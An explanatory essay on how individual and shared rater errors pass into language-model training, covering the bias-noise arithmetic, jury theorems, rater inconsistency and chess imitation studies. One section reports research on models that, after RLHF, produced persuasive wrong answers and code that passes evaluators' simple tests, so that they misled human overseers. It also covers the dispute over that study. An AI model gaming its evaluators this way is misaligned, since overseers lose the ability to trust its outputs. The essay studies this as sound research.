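# Individual rater errors and errors shared across training text

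## Individual error, shared error and what averaging does to each

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from people in two stages. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a corpus, a body of text by millions of authors, much of it from the web. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word slightly more probable. After this stage, the model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. So the developers pay people, known as raters, to judge its outputs, most often by choosing the better of two answers, and use those judgements to train the model further.

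A model can pick up human mistakes from both its training text and its raters. One rater clicks on the wrong answer late in a shift, and another misreads the question. Errors like these largely cancel out when a developer averages enough ratings, because different people err in different directions. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that almost everyone makes in the same direction. Some researchers propose basing the training reward on concepts the model has already learned from its corpus, instead of on raters' verdicts. This could make the reward more accurate if an error that most raters make cancels out across the corpus, but not if the people who wrote the corpus mostly made the same error.

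### Rewards from raters and rewards from inside the model

A model in training produces far more answers than people could read. Developers therefore collect a limited set of rater judgements and use them to train a reward model, which is a second model, usually a language model itself, that predicts how a rater would rate an output. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes a known weakness of this method. Many different scoring rules fit the same limited set of comparisons, and a flexible reward model can learn one that fails on new cases. Shared rater error is a separate problem that better fitting does not fix, because a reward model that predicted raters perfectly would still give a high score to a wrong answer that raters like.

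The alternative starts from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. An internal representation is a pattern in those activations that carries a piece of information, such as whether a statement is true. A probe is a small classifier that estimates one such property from the activations, for instance a 90% probability that the statement is false. An internal-representation reward is a training reward computed from the model's own activations, usually through a probe, instead of from a rater's verdict on the finished output.

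Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire built a reward of this type to make a model retract or correct its own false claims. They argue that a model which has learned the patterns in its data should already represent the concepts behind those patterns, so a probe only has to find them. A simple probe can also express far fewer rules than a full reward model, so there are fewer ways for it to fit the labels and still be wrong. The probe still needs labels, which in this case came from another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searched the web to check factual claims. An internal reward therefore also depends on outside judgement about which pattern of activations counts as "true".

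### The mean of many judgements

Suppose a question has a correct numerical answer t, say a score out of 100 for the accuracy of an essay, and n raters each estimate it. Write the judgement of rater i as

x_i = t + b + e_i

where b is a bias that all the raters share and e_i is the rater's individual error. The individual errors average zero and have variance s², so s is the typical size of one person's error around the group's average.

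Now take the mean of all n judgements. Every judgement contains t and b, so the mean contains them unchanged, and its error is b plus the mean of the individual errors. Squaring this gives three terms: b², twice b times the mean individual error, and the square of the mean individual error. The middle term is zero in expectation, because the individual errors average zero. As for the last, the variances of n independent errors add up to ns², and dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves s²/n. Therefore

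expected squared error of the mean = b² + s²/n.

More raters shrink s²/n towards zero. They do nothing to b², which does not contain n.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein gave the two terms their popular names in the book *Noise* (2021). Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that bias is the average error and noise is the variability of error. For a single judgement (n = 1), the formula reduces to bias squared plus noise squared. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use the example of a shooting arcade in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, where each team of five shares one rifle. A biased team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, and one would bet on a sixth shot landing in the same place. A bent sight on the shared rifle would produce this pattern, and taking more shots would not correct it.

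The spread of a set of judgements gives an estimate of s but no information about b. Close agreement between raters shows a developer that they are consistent, but the developer needs other evidence to tell whether they are right.

The classic example of averaging working well is a competition to guess the weight of an ox. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, analysed 787 legible cards from a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Some were butchers and farmers, while others had little relevant knowledge. Galton reported a median guess of 1,207 lb and a true weight of 1,198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton’s Forecasting Competition*, used the archive to correct Galton's copying errors. The corrected median was 1,208 lb, and the mean guess was 1,197 lb, the same as the ox's corrected weight.

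The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb. If the individual errors were independent, s²/n alone would put the mean of 787 guesses off by about 2.2 lb, so the exact match was partly luck. It also required a shared bias of a few pounds at most, which averaging doesn't guarantee for other crowds or other quantities. The method of pooling mattered too. More than half of the guesses were above 1,200 lb, so a majority vote on whether the ox weighed more than 1,200 lb would have been wrong, although the mean of the same guesses was right.

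When raters compare two answers, each rater votes for one, so a bias that raises both answers equally doesn't affect the vote. The harmful bias, b, is the difference between the biases for the two answers, as when raters give extra credit to the longer one.

### When the individual errors are correlated

The term s²/n rests on independence. Suppose instead that any two raters' individual errors have correlation r, so that when one rater guesses too high on an item the others tend to as well. The variance of the sum now has two parts: n variances of s² each, and n(n − 1) covariances of rs² each. Dividing by n² gives s²/n + rs²(n − 1)/n, and collecting terms,

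expected squared error of the mean = b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University and the chapter *Random Forests* in Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman's textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* both derive the variance part of this formula for averages of statistical models. As n grows, (1 − r)/n approaches zero but r does not change, so the variance never falls below rs².

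If s = 10 and b = 0, the expected squared error with 100 independent raters is 100/100 = 1, so the typical error (its square root) is 1.0. With r = 0.2, the expected squared error rises to 100 × (0.2 + 0.8/100) = 20.8, and the typical error to about 4.6. The last column of the table shows independent errors with a constant bias of 5.

| Raters | b = 0, r = 0 | b = 0, r = 0.2 | b = 5, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
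| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Going from 100 raters to 1,000 cuts the typical error of the independent panel by two thirds, but cuts that of the correlated panel by only about 2%. A panel of 100 raters with a correlation of 0.2 is as accurate as 4.8 independent raters, and no panel with that correlation, however large, is more accurate than five (1/r) independent raters.

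The two right-hand columns look alike because someone averaging the ratings of a single item cannot tell a constant bias from an error the raters share. Each correlated error has a common part, with variance rs², and a private part, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging removes the private parts and leaves b plus the common part for that item. The Carnegie Mellon notes describe the same result as a limit, in which the average of correlated variables converges to a random value instead of the true mean. A developer who knows the truth for a few items can estimate a constant bias and subtract it everywhere, but a common error that changes from item to item has to be found separately for each one.

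If r sets the floor, lowering r can reduce error more than raising n. Random forests, the subject of the textbook chapter, do this by averaging many decision trees, each grown on a resampled version of the same data. Each branching is chosen from a random subset of the variables, which makes the trees less likely to make the same mistake. On a spam-filtering test, the error rate was 4.88%, compared with 5.4% for plain averaging of trees. The equivalent for raters would be to recruit people who use different evidence and methods. Recruiting more people of the same sort, under the same instructions, would raise n without changing r.

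### Majority votes

Most ratings are choices, and the first mathematical result on pooled choices dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published his essay on the probability of majority decisions. Each voter chooses between two options, one of which is correct. If the voters are independent and each is right with the same probability p above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes approaches p, which is more than half.

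If each rater has a p = 60% chance of being right, the majority of a panel of 101 independent raters is right about 98% of the time. If p = 40%, the panel is right about 2% of the time, far less often than a single rater. A majority vote amplifies whatever leaning the voters have, so it matters whether p is above one half on each question or only on average over many questions.

A rater's chance of being right is rarely above one half on every question. Raters who work alone and never speak to each other can still make the same errors, because isolation prevents them from influencing each other but doesn't remove common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared surroundings such as noise or heat. One rater's error makes it more likely that a common cause was misleading, and therefore that the others are wrong too. Broomell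 and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled the correlation between judges as a function of five quantities, including the number of cues the judges use and how reliable the judges are. The correlation among the cues proved central. If confident prose, neat formatting and length tend to occur together in AI answers, two raters who attend to different ones of these will still tend to pick the same answer.

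Suppose instead that three quarters of the questions are easy, so that each rater is right 70% of the time, and one quarter are misleading, so that each is right only 30% of the time. The average is still 60%, but the majority of 101 raters is now right on about 75% of the questions instead of 98%. The majority is almost always right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the misleading ones, where it does worse than a single rater. Adding more raters does not help. A modest correlation of 0.125 between any two raters' correctness causes this loss.

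The 75% figure is an instance of a general result that the encyclopedia calls the Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem. The theorem assumes that votes are independent once their common causes are held fixed, and that voters are competent in most circumstances but not all. As the group grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

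Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's limit still holds when votes are correlated, as long as the average correlation between voters is small enough. Kaniovski (2008) found that positive correlation lowers a jury's competence, and that enlarging such a jury can lower its competence further up to a certain size and raise it beyond that size. None of these results makes a group's majority reliable on a question where a common cause pushes most members to the wrong side.

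The formulas all require that a correct answer exists. There is one for the date of a battle or the validity of a proof, but there may be none for the choice between two poems, where a leaning that all raters share could be a taste rather than an error. Many ratings of AI answers mix fact and taste, since a rater judging which reply is more helpful weighs both accuracy and tone. The formulas apply only to the part of the judgement that can be true or false.

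### Three groups that can share an error

The size of the bias b depends on which group of judgements one averages over. Three groups matter for training language models: one person's successive judgements, those of the raters a developer hires, and those of the people who wrote the corpus.

*How noisy is your company*, a strategy+business review of the book by Kahneman and his co-authors, explains their division of noise into three kinds. Level noise is variation in people's average judgements (some judges sentence more harshly than others), pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases, and occasion noise is variation within one person, such as a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. Asking one radiologist ten times would average out the occasion noise, but that radiologist's lasting severity, and any blind spot for a certain kind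 of shadow, would appear in all ten readings and so behave as bias. If ten radiologists are asked once each, their personal severities and blind spots begin to cancel too, so they behave as noise in the group's judgements.

The same step leads from the raters to the corpus. Break a single rater's judgement into more parts:

x = t + c + g + p + o

Here c is the average error of the corpus's authors on the question, and g is the amount by which the average hired rater differs from the average author. The rater's lasting difference from the other raters is p, and the rater's momentary error is o. In the earlier notation, b = c + g, and the individual error is p + o.

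| Judgements averaged | Error that remains |
|---|---|
| One rater, on many occasions | c + g + p |
| Many hired raters | c + g |
| Many authors of the corpus | c |

The individual parts, p and o, make up idiosyncratic error. When g is large and c is small, the error is shared by the raters. Most of those hired make the same mistake, although published text contains better judgements. When c is large, the error is shared across the corpus, because most of the people who wrote the training text made the mistake too.

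The arithmetic allows g to be large while c is small, as an invented case shows. Two AI answers give different doses for a common medicine. The wrong answer is longer and sounds more confident, and seven raters in ten choose it. The majority of 101 such raters, who are independent apart from this shared bias, will choose the wrong dose more than 99.99% of the time, and a reward model fitted to their choices will score the wrong answer higher. In the corpus, nine in ten of the passages that mention the dose give it correctly, so the majority of 101 independent passages would almost certainly be right. A reward that drew on the corpus majority could then correct the raters, but a probe fitted to the raters' verdicts might or might not pick up that majority.

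There are reasons to expect that raters sometimes err together on questions that published text gets right. Hired raters work from one set of instructions, see the same pair of answers side by side, and have limited time for each. These are all common causes in the encyclopedia's sense, and the people who wrote the training text were not subject to them. Writers also choose their subjects, and someone who writes about drug doses probably knows more about them than a rater who is assigned an answer on doses. How often raters make such shared errors is an empirical question that rating data can help settle.

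However, the formula allows c to be larger than c + g. If c = 1 and g = 5, moving from raters to corpus cuts the lasting error from 6 to 1. If c = 6 and g = −5, the same move raises it from 1 to 6. The second case could arise where a developer gives raters a reliable reference work and asks them about a popular myth, because the raters look the matter up, while most of the people who wrote the corpus repeated what they had heard.

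A large corpus protects against error less than its size suggests, because authors read and copy one another. Jury theorists model this by having each voter copy an opinion leader with some probability, and an encyclopedia or a news agency can be the opinion leader for thousands of writers. By the formula for correlated errors, a million authors whose errors have a correlation of only 0.01 are equivalent to about 100 independent ones. A language model also learns to reproduce the whole mixture of what people wrote, and favours the most common answer only under certain conditions. Even then, it has learned the majority view of the people who wrote the text, which is wrong on any question where a common source misled most of them.

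## Paid raters who compare AI answers

Researchers can measure individual rater error in two ways. They can show one rater the same pair of AI answers twice to see how much the rater's choice varies between occasions, or show the pair to several raters, which also captures lasting differences between them. Neither method detects errors that all the raters share. Finding those requires checking the raters' choices against a better judgement, for instance by looking up every factual claim, which is too expensive to do for a whole training set.

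### How far raters agree

Researchers usually correct agreement for chance with measures such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by guessing and 1 means they always agree. If raters pick each of two options half the time and agree 80% of the time, their kappa is 0.6, because guessing alone would produce 50% agreement.

Agreement between raters varies widely with the task. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked workers from the recruitment site Prolific to mark errors in AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Agreement, measured on a similar scale, was 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request but 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, which takes more work to check.

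Raters also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat a total of 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same answer both times in 68% of the comparisons. They repeated their choice in 17 of the 29 comparisons where they had first found one answer only slightly better. If a rater picks a favourite with probability q each time, the chance of making the same choice twice is q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.68 when q is 0.8. Leaving ties aside, the result fits raters who have a lasting preference and depart from it one time in five. Averaging a few such sittings would remove most of this error, since the majority of five would match the lasting preference about 94% of the time.

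Other raters are more consistent when they repeat a rating. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. When they scored the same pair again with the answers in reverse order, no score changed by more than one point. Yet agreement between raters on similarity of meaning was only 0.33, so most of their disagreement must have come from lasting differences in how they understood the question.

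Some lasting differences between raters are predictable. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system, from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings on average, while male, liberal or more educated raters gave lower ones. Such traits explained only about 2% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 27% for features of the requests. Still, if a developer hires mostly one kind of person, that group's leaning biases the whole panel.

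Pooled ratings can be very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a dataset of preferences about advertising in AI answers, reports a reliability of about 0.97 between random halves of its ratings. Individual raters agreed just as closely in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), where nine raters judged 300 AI answers and the average correlation between any two raters was 0.967. Figures like these rule out large individual errors, but a taste for longer answers shared by all the raters would have raised them.

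### Preferences constructed on the spot

Averaging ratings recovers a preference only if the raters had one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many raters had no preference to recover. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues' first evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset of scores that people gave to chatbot replies. They looked at 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored, and in 136 pairs (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted, and it was about 55% in a check on a much larger pool. The researchers also classified 44 inconsistencies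 that involved identical exchanges. They labeled 57% "non-attitudes", where the content gave no basis for any preference, and 32% constructed preferences. Because these ratings were already known to be inconsistent, the shares do not show how common either type is among ratings in general.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a rewording of it. The evidence is thin because it rests on three pairs that one researcher judged equivalent.

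When raters form a preference on the spot, the error is individual if each rater happens to notice something different, and shared if the layout or the answer draws everyone's attention to the same thing. If raters tend to prefer the answer on the left, for example, a developer can shuffle the order, as in *LLMAdBench*, so that this shared tendency favours each answer half the time and becomes noise. Shuffling doesn't correct a tendency to prefer longer or more confident answers, because an answer has the same length and tone on either side.

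Instructions are another influence that raters share. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between raters from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, although the raters confirmed that the task was the same. A developer could give different raters different wordings so that the effects of the wordings partly cancel out. Agreement would fall, but the average rating might become more accurate.

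*Position* claims that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median level of inconsistency, repeatedly drew five at random, and used 50 out of 100 as the cut-off for "harmful". Compared with draws from all the raters, the majority label changed for 17 requests when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Seventeen of the 150 requests is 11.3%. The published 18.6% would fit the sum of the two counts (28 out of 150 is 18.7%), or 17 flips among about 91 requests if the analysis left out the rest.

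The abstract also states that filtering shifts the mean rating by over 13 points, but that figure is the gap between the two halves' mean ratings. The full panel includes the consistent half, so removing the other half would shift the panel's mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by dividing the variance of a rater's scores within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance in random groups of that rater's scores. This measure can also mislead, because the requests in PluriHarms range from harmless to dangerous by design. A rater who distinguishes mild requests from severe ones within a theme can look inconsistent, while one who gives every mention of self-harm a high score looks consistent. This could partly explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher harm ratings. Most of the dataset also consists of borderline requests, whose labels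 flip most easily, and no independent standard shows which of two harm labels is right.

The less consistent half of the panel was more permissive on average, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and mean harm rating. If these raters are mistaken, their mistakes tend in the same direction and so do not cancel out.

### Fatigue

Mistakes that raters make when tired cancel out if different raters make them on different pairs of answers. A developer can encourage this by giving each rater the pairs in a different order. If everyone works through the same list, they all judge the same pairs last, when they are tired.

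Tired raters make the same errors when fatigue pushes them towards the same shortcut. A rater too tired to read two long answers closely can still see which one is longer, tidier and more confident. If every tired rater then prefers the longer answer, shuffling the list of comparisons spreads the error evenly over the dataset but doesn't remove it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument formally for stress and for exposure to distressing material. Suppose that raters choose answer A with probability p under normal conditions, that a fraction f of the ratings come from raters under strain, and that strain raises the probability of choosing A by δ. The expected share of votes for A is then

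(1 − f)p + f(p + δ) = p + fδ.

With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, the share rises by three points, say from 50% to 53%, no matter how many raters vote. If a reward model fits these votes exactly, the difference between its scores for the two answers shifts by about 0.12. Training with this reward model can make a leaning that is hardly visible in the votes obvious in the model's answers. RLHF usually includes a penalty of strength λ that keeps the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, the shift multiplies the odds that the trained model gives A instead of B by e^(0.12/λ), or about 3.3 if λ is 0.1.

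These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for the effect but do not measure it. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent and abusive material. They note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. The audit would test whether raters' choices drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts. One of their main predictions is that raters come to prefer unconditionally comforting replies as their exposure to distressing material grows. Testing this requires companies' private records. If choices stay stable after accounting for changes in topic, instructions and model version, the hypothesis loses support.

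### Time pressure

A rater who runs out of time and guesses adds noise. Guessing pulls the vote towards an even split and can produce a majority for the wrong answer only by chance. A wrong majority that isn't due to chance requires raters to share a shortcut, which a tight deadline encourages because everyone turns to whatever they can check quickly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how accurately people working under a time limit judged a model's outputs from before and after RLHF. In a reading task, 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, and saw the model's argument for one of them. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Correct judgements earned higher pay. RLHF barely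 improved the model's accuracy in either task, but it made the evaluators less accurate.

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading; reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading; reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
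| Programming; reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Guessing between two answers gives an error rate of 50%, so an error rate of 58.5% suggests that something led the evaluators towards the wrong answer. Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible people cannot explain the result. Laziness cannot explain it either, since the evaluators spent at least as much time on the post-RLHF outputs.

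If each evaluator independently accepts a wrong answer with probability 46.7%, a majority of nine accepts it about 42% of the time. If that probability is 70.2%, the majority accepts it about 90% of the time, so adding evaluators would have made wrong acceptances more common in the reading task.

The programming task shows how separate people can come to make the same mistake. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. A program that fails only on complicated inputs passes nearly everyone's tests. Incorrect programs typically failed an evaluator's first test before RLHF, but often passed every test afterwards. They were also harder to read after RLHF, so evaluators depended more on their tests.

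Researchers dispute how often ordinary RLHF produces such outputs. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the training process had cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. When they supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. They tested only one setting and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

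The criticism therefore weakens the claim that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It leaves the evidence about the evaluators' behaviour largely intact, because they were judging persuasive but wrong outputs regardless of what caused them. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of time pressure. The time limits were the same before and after RLHF, so the increase in errors came from the change in the outputs. Varying the time limit for the same outputs would show how much of the error came from haste.

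Wen and colleagues also tried replacing the evaluators with a probe. They trained it on a model's activations for true and false statements about being a helpful AI, then used it to look for incorrect outputs. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the models from this experiment.

### Missing expertise

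Raters who know different things make different mistakes, and those who don't know the answer may guess. Both kinds of error tend to cancel out across many raters. Errors are less likely to cancel when raters who can't judge a claim go by how it sounds, because a confident tone makes much the same impression on everyone.

Hosking and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 1,500 AI answers. In hidden instructions, they asked the models to respond in a cautious and uncertain way or an assertive and persuasive way, or they left the tone unspecified. Other instructions varied the complexity of the language. Crowd raters then marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers with a factual error.

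| Tone of the answers | According to crowd raters | According to the careful check |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Unchanged | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most factual errors, and the crowd raters found the fewest in them. A developer who relied on the crowd would have ranked the three tones in exactly the wrong order. Individual rater errors would have made the differences between the tones less clear, but not reversed the ranking.

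The percentages are rough because the careful check covered about 60 answers for each type of instruction, and Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased. Pooling the ratings may also have lowered the crowd's figures. In their first experiment, which had a similar design, they combined four ratings by taking the most common one, so an error that only one of the four raters noticed was not counted.

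Carelessness does not explain the result well, because raters in the first experiment scored answers taken from a different question below the genuine answer over 97% of the time. Haste may have contributed. The instructions asked raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but raters earned £0.60 per pair and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical rater spent less than three minutes on two answers and a list of possible errors. A specialist could have spotted some errors in that time, so lack of time and lack of knowledge probably reinforced each other.

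The same preferences appear in overall quality scores. Assertiveness correlated with perceived quality (0.68), although better answers may also sound more assertive. Refusing a request lowered the score far more than a factual error did. Raters preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. Hosking and colleagues also cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers attributed the preference to a wordy, chatty style.

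### Majority labels and rater-quality models

The simplest way to combine ratings is to take the majority label, which corrects individual slips but keeps any leaning most raters share. A more elaborate method also estimates which raters are reliable. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979. It starts with the majority label for each item and estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their answers with those labels. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the results settle. In the simplest form, a rater with estimated accuracy *a* gets a weight of ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)).

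This method works well against careless raters. Someone who clicks at random agrees with the others only half the time, and so gets a weight near zero. But the method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy because it assumes that raters make their errors independently once the true answer is fixed. If raters share an error, agreement can be evidence of inaccuracy.

Suppose ten raters judge 100 pairs of answers. In 80 pairs the better answer is easy to recognise, and in the other 20 the wrong answer is longer and more confident. On those 20 pairs, seven raters go by length and confidence, while three check the facts. Every rater also slips at random on one pair in 20. The three careful raters are right 95% of the time and the other seven 77%. But the majority vote is wrong on nearly all of the misleading pairs, so the model estimates the reverse, about 95% for the seven and 77% for the three.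 It gives each of the seven a weight of 2.9 and each careful rater a weight of 1.2. On a misleading pair, a vote of 7 to 3 for the wrong answer becomes a weighted vote of 20.6 to 3.6.

A developer who drops raters for disagreeing with the majority makes the same mistake and would remove the three careful raters first. Collecting more ratings from the same pool would reduce the uncertainty in the model's estimates without correcting them.

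Test questions with known answers can correct the weights. If they include misleading pairs in the right proportion, the model estimates the raters' accuracies correctly, and the three careful raters outvote the other seven by 8.8 to 8.5. If the test questions are all easy, everyone scores about 95% and the vote stays at 7 to 3. Attention checks are usually easy because they are meant to catch people who are not reading.

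In *TaP* (2025), language models used as raters agreed with one another on more than 90% of a sample of comparisons, more often than the human raters did. Their agreement with people was mostly near 80%, with a maximum of 90%. Models that learned from similar text may share errors too, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

### Careful labelling by experts

Checks in these same studies provide the best evidence that much of the raters' error is avoidable. Hosking and colleagues found nearly five times as many factual errors as the crowd did in the answers whose tone was unchanged. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who read the passages without a time limit. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct during training, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.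 In all these cases, anyone who took enough care could have judged better, so the error came from the hired raters and their working conditions.

Better instructions may also help. When Hosking and colleagues asked raters to check for a list of specific errors before giving an overall score, the scores tracked almost every type of error more closely than those of raters who had not seen the list. This may be partly because raters wanted their scores to be consistent with the errors they had just marked. Hosking and colleagues also suggest training raters and paying them for accuracy, but they did not test either.

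Wen and colleagues regard careful labels as too expensive for large-scale training. The benefit of careful labeling can also be lost when a reward model is trained on the labels. In the reading task, one reward model was trained on labels from people who had no time limit, yet evaluators still accepted far more wrong answers after a language model was trained against it. Chandna and colleagues point out that this reward model was not given the passage, so it had no way to check which arguments the text supported.

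*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback, notes that experts can also disagree. Adding experts will help if their errors are independent, but most of those a developer hires may belong to one school of thought. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in *AI alignment is a human problem* that work beyond unaided human expertise is becoming harder to check. An expert who cannot verify a proof or a long program may judge it by its style, as a crowd rater does. Experts who learned from the same textbooks will repeat the textbooks' mistakes, no matter how much time they have.

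## Models that outperform the players and experts they learned from

Before any rater judges its answers, a language model learns by imitating its corpus. A model that learns from thousands of people combines their behaviour, and the combination can be better than any of them if their mistakes differ. This can take the model past the ceiling described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models with rewards, which says that a model that copies its demonstrators perfectly will match them but not pass them. Researchers have tested this idea on chess, where players have ratings and an engine can judge every move.

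### Imitation produces a mixture

A model trained on chess games sees the moves so far and assigns a probability to each possible next move. Its training penalty is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the move the player actually made. If 60% of players choose one move in a certain position and 40% choose another, a model that gives the first move probability q has an average penalty of

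−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = 0.6. The model therefore does best when its probabilities equal the frequencies of the players' moves, bad moves included. If k players contribute equally, it learns the average of their habits,

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y | x),

where f_i(y | x) is the probability that player i makes move y in position x.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) first prove in *Transcendence* that a model that samples from the mixture is at most as good as the best player, even with unlimited data and a perfect fit (Proposition 1). Sampling a move from the mixture is equivalent to picking one of the k players at random and letting that player move. The expected quality of the model's moves is therefore the average of the players' qualities, which cannot exceed the best player's. The proof assumes that all players contribute equally in every position.

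Developers can change how a model samples its moves with a setting called the temperature, τ. In the usual method, the software raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model samples in proportion to its original probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely moves, and near zero the model almost always makes its most probable move.

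Since the mixture averages over the players, its most probable move is the one with the most support among them. Low-temperature sampling makes a model pick its most probable output, so it amounts to a plurality vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can beat the best player at low temperatures if and only if the moves that win this vote are better on average than the best player's moves.

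### One position and five players

Suppose the best move in a position gives a 70% chance of winning the game and any blunder gives 20%. Five players each find the best move 40% of the time and blunder otherwise, so each has a winning chance of 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%. If each player has a different favourite blunder, the mixture of their moves gives the best move a probability of 40% and each of the five blunders 12%. If all five have the same favourite blunder, each player's winning chance is still 40%, but the mixture gives that blunder a probability of 60%.

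| Temperature | Different blunders: best move played, chance of winning | Same blunder: best move played, chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40%, 40% | 40%, 40% |
| 0.5 | 69%, 54% | 31%, 35% |
| 0.1 | over 99%, 70% | 2%, 21% |

At a temperature of 1, both models match the players. At 0.1, the model that learned from different blunders nearly always finds a move that each player usually misses. The model that learned from the same blunder plays that blunder 98% of the time, which makes it worse than any of the five players.

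Condorcet's voters had to be right more than half the time because they had only two options. Here 40% is enough when the rest of the vote is split among different blunders, and with more options a much smaller share can be enough. Consider a player who finds the best move 10% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all 30 legal moves. The best move has a probability of 10% + 90%/30 = 13%, compared with 3% for each of the others. A low-temperature model trained on enough of this player's games would always make the best move. The same arithmetic applies to ten players who each know the best move in a different tenth of the positions and guess in the rest.

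### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained three models, each with 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on games from the free chess site Lichess. The games came from a database of about one billion played between January and October 2023. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300, and the third from players rated up to 1500. On this scale, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000. The models learned to continue the written record of a game one character at a time, without being given the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board.

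The researchers rated each model by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. They had previously estimated these levels' Lichess ratings at 1552, 1842 and 2142. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

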